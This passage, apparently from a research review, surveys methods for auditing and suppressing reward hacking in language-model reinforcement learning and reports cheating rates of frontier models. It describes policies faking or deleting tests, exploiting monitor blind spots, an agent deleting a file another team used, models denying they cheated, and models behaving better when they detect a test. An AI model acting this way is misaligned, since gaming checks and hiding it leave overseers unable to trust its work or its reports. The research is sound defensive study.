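| None | – | 53.4% |
| A third of accepted outputs, chosen singly at random | Reflected penalty | 45.6–55.8% |
| A third, in whole groups chosen at random | Reflected penalty | 36.3–51.7% |
| A third, groups with fewest acceptances first | Reflected penalty | near 0% |
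| Eight groups with fewest acceptances | Failure reward | 46.4% |
| Eight random groups | Failure reward | 42.5% |
| Eight groups with fewest acceptances | Reflected penalty | 0.04% |
| All accepted outputs | Failure reward | 1.4–21.1% |

Ranges cover three runs. The audit order and the penalty both mattered: the best order failed when caught hacks only lost their reward, and the reflected penalty failed when audits were random. The method that combined the two removed hacking within about ten steps. It used about half as many audits as random auditing because the audit budget shrank as fewer outputs were accepted.

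Auditing everything and removing the reward for every hack didn't reliably work either. One likely reason is that some outputs solve the problem correctly but also supply their own test function. The strong check passes these outputs, so training keeps reinforcing the habit that produces hacks. With random group audits, 84% to 95% of outputs late in training contained such a function, compared with less than 0.4% under the successful method.

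On held-out LeetCode problems, the successful method cut hacking to at most 0.3%, while random group audits left it at 49% to 62%. The share of problems solved correctly was about the same. In Countdown-Code, random group audits ended with 50.1% hacks and low-pass audits with 0.08%. The low-pass policy also answered 5.3 percentage points more held-out problems correctly. A full audit with the reflected penalty used more than three times as many audits but was no better on average, and its accuracy stayed within about two points of the low-pass method's in all three runs.

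### How far the budget can shrink

Auditing 20% of accepted outputs also suppressed hacking in the LeetCode environment. At 10%, hacking stayed above 40% in both runs because the corrections no longer outweighed the reinforcement in unaudited groups. With a much heavier penalty at that budget, hacking fell to 2.0%, then climbed to 10.2% by the end of the run and 44.9% when training continued. Multiplying the change in the audited groups' advantages by about three brought hacking down to 0.04%, but Li and colleagues tried this in only one run.

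That scaling resembles a standard statistical method for random audits. If a developer audits each accepted output with 28% probability, dividing every correction by 0.28 makes the average correction the same as in a full audit. In Countdown-Code, a caught hack then gets a reward of about −5.9 instead of −0.8. This suppressed hacking, but held-out accuracy ended 6 to 12 points below the low-pass method's. A version that corrects the advantages of whole groups lost 8 to 12 points in Countdown-Code, although it came close to the low-pass method in the LeetCode environment. Since a full audit didn't lose this accuracy, the loss must come from noise in the individual updates and from how the method spreads its audits.

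GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the noise worse when the corrections apply to single outputs. Suppose a group of eight has four hacks and four failures, and a random audit catches one hack. The caught hack's reward of −5.9 lowers the group's mean so much that the three uncaught hacks each get an advantage of 0.59, more than the 0.17 each failure gets. When Li and colleagues kept this division, hacking levelled off at 19%.

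A developer can partly test an audit plan before using it. Li and colleagues sampled outputs to about 1,000 prompts from each run's starting policy and calculated whether the total advantage on hacks would be positive or negative under the plan. The sign correctly predicted whether training would suppress hacking in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded predictions in advance. The size of the total was less informative, as one plan had a more negative total than the low-pass method but did worse in training.

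The low-pass order also depends on catching hacking early. In LeetCode runs that only removed the reward, hacking spread until over 80% of hacks were in groups with at least 12 accepted outputs. By then, the groups with the fewest accepted outputs contained no more hacks than randomly chosen groups. Nobody has tested whether hacking returns after the 40 steps, or whether the method works on larger models.

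### When the stronger check has blind spots

Li and colleagues assume that the strong check is reliable and that its errors don't depend on the policy. This was reasonable for arithmetic and a full test suite, but will be less so for an AI judge or a hurried expert. The reflected penalty makes wrongful rejections especially harmful. If the only accepted output in a group of 16 is correct and the auditor wrongly labels it a hack, the output's advantage changes from 3.75 to −3.75. The low-pass order sends these lone accepted outputs to the auditor first.

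A blind spot can be worse, because punishing the hacks that an auditor detects can make the others more profitable. Take a group of eight with four detectable hacks, one undetectable hack and three failures. Before any audit, all five hacks get an advantage of 0.72. If the developer removes the reward from the four detectable ones, the undetectable hack becomes the group's only success and its advantage rises to 2.47. (A correct solution in its place would get the same boost, so the result depends on which the policy produces more often.)

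In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) saw this happen with Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code. Their monitor caught every output that replaced the test with one that trivially passes, but no other hack. Without a penalty for detected hacks, the policy replaced the test in most outputs. With the penalty, the policy stopped doing so completely but learned to delete the check that each number appears only once, which it did in about 26% of outputs, up from 1.6% before reinforcement learning. A developer who trusted the monitor would have concluded that the trained policy never cheated.

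### Confining what the model learns from hacks

Ward and colleagues' alternative, called GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which weights an output can update. They freeze the model's original weights and add two small sets of new ones, the "retain" and "forget" adapters. Outputs that the monitor flags update only the forget adapter, at double strength, while all other outputs update both. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. The researchers also trained the retain adapter alone on separate programming problems that offered no way to cheat, so that the model would work well without the forget adapter.

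During training, the model with both adapters used the trivial test in up to 38% of outputs. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, hacking of all kinds fell to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When they updated both adapters on every output and then deleted one, the model still hacked about 22% of the time, so deleting an adapter wasn't enough by itself.

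This worked even though undetected hacks could still have updated the retain adapter, probably because the policy rarely produced any. It already earned full reward from the trivial test, so other hacks offered little or no advantage. That can't be the only explanation, since GRAFT also suppressed hacking in some of six simpler environments where undetected hacks occurred throughout training. Ward and colleagues suggest that what the forget adapter learns from detected hacks may also cover similar undetected ones, but they have only weak evidence for this.

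With GRAFT, if the model with both adapters produces only hacks, it has no legitimate solutions to learn from. Some useful skills may also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed. In several environments, the final model did worse at the task than one trained with a penalty. The monitors were simple rules with known blind spots, chosen because penalties fail in those settings, so the experiments don't show how often penalties fail in ordinary training.

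### Searching for the grader's flaws

A developer can train another model to look for flaws in the reward model before the policy finds them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a Hacker to get high scores from a fixed reward model, and an Auditor to recognise the outputs that earned those scores by exploiting it. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor catches it, so training pushes it towards exploits that the Auditor doesn't yet detect.

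The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations rather than its final score. Across 500 genuine and 500 exploitative outputs that all scored highly, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for the genuine outputs and 0.89 for the exploitative ones. The Auditor's estimates that the outputs were genuine averaged 0.89 and 0.21, respectively. The reward model's activations therefore contained information about the exploits that its score didn't reflect.

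In the second stage, the researchers train the actual policy and multiply its reward by the Auditor's estimate raised to a power, usually 2. An estimate of 0.89 keeps about 79% of the reward, and an estimate of 0.21 keeps about 4%. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | KL penalty | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
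| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Gaming of visible tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Hidden tests passed on first attempt | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The retrained reward model learned from the same Hacker's outputs, so the last two columns suggest that the Auditor adds something beyond better training data. The Auditor wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of genuine outputs and missed 5% to 9% of exploits.

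Even with the Auditor, the policy gamed the visible tests almost five times as often as before training. The Auditor is best treated as a second learned grader with its own blind spots. It stays fixed during the second stage, so it can't learn about exploits that the Hacker never tried. It also transfers poorly between some kinds of hacking. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an Auditor trained on sycophancy scored only 0.58 at detecting gamed tests, and one trained on overlong answers scored 0.55.

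### Detecting when hacking begins

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment in which researchers can tell when hacking starts. An AI judge grades outputs with a rubric, and a second judge adds half a point whenever it detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. The first judge's score is the clean reward.

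They date the onset to the first step at which two smoothed measurements have each passed a threshold. One is the average gap between the biased and clean scores, and the other is the share of high-scoring outputs that contain the rewarded feature. Any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so they try 12 pairs and take the step that comes up most often.

Hacking appeared in six of eight runs with Qwen3-4B, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start later when the feature was rarer among good outputs than among bad ones early in training, which fits Egashira and colleagues' findings about conditional advantage. For example, rewarding certain words led to hacking at step 116 on an instruction-following dataset, where those words were slightly more common in good outputs. On a medical dataset, where they were less common in good outputs, hacking began at step 460. A developer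 who audited the first 60 steps would have found no hacking in any of the six runs. Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly. In five of the six runs, the frequency of the feature grew by at least 40% over the next 100 steps.

Real training has no separate clean score, so a developer must estimate it, for example by auditing a small random sample at regular intervals. Wang and colleagues also introduce an AI agent that looks for the onset in training logs of prompts, outputs and scores. The limits on monitoring imply that the agent can't find the onset from the scores alone. If it succeeds, it must do so by judging the outputs itself, so it too acts as a second grader and can share the first one's errors.

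### Audits in a large training run

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the company combined adversarial search with audits for two models, with 310 billion and about a trillion parameters. Many tasks were to repair bugs in real software. A common hack was to find the published fix instead of working it out, for example by installing a newer version of the package and reading its code.

Before training, the developers removed leftover files that could reveal solutions and restricted network access. An agent then searched the environments for remaining exploits. It found many that had never appeared in training, and the developers repeated the cleaning and searching until the agent found no more.

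During training, another agent compared successful and failed attempts at the same coding task. It could read the attempts in full, inspect the code and run its own tests. When it confirmed that an attempt had depended on a leaked or outside answer, it set the reward to zero before the software computed the advantages. The developers also used new exploits found in separate offline audits to improve the environments. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout both runs. Grading, which covered more than the search for hacks, accounted for about $330,000, or 12.7%, of the larger model's $2.6 million reinforcement learning cost.

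Setting the reward to zero is the kind of correction that failed in some of Li and colleagues' runs. A weaker correction may have been enough for Xiaomi because it checked many more outputs and had already closed most of the easy exploits. The 2% includes only hacks that the agent confirmed. Each training step used about 25,000 outputs, so if 2% were confirmed hacks and the agent caught 80% of all hacks, about 125 hacks would still earn full reward at every step. Xiaomi doesn't estimate how many hacks its agent missed or compare these runs with ones that left the rewards uncorrected.

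### How often current models cheat

The latest measurements of finished models come from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, its test of reward hacking has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one, the user asked for more space in a shared storage area, and an agent deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) give these rates:

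| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates. The difference between 4% and 60% is far too large to be due to chance, but the low rates are less precise than they look because repeats of one scenario aren't independent tests of a model's general behaviour. Even if a model never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios, it might still cheat in up to about 11% of such scenarios (the 95% upper bound).

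Results also vary greatly between tests. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. On another benchmark, still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two had the same rate in Gray Swan's test.

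Those figures come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which also gives a reason to doubt low rates. In one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The results are tentative and come from a few days' work, but a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will have a lower rate in tests than in ordinary use. Random audits of ordinary work are less open to this problem if the developer selects the outputs after the model has written them, because nothing in the prompt then distinguishes the audited tasks from the rest.
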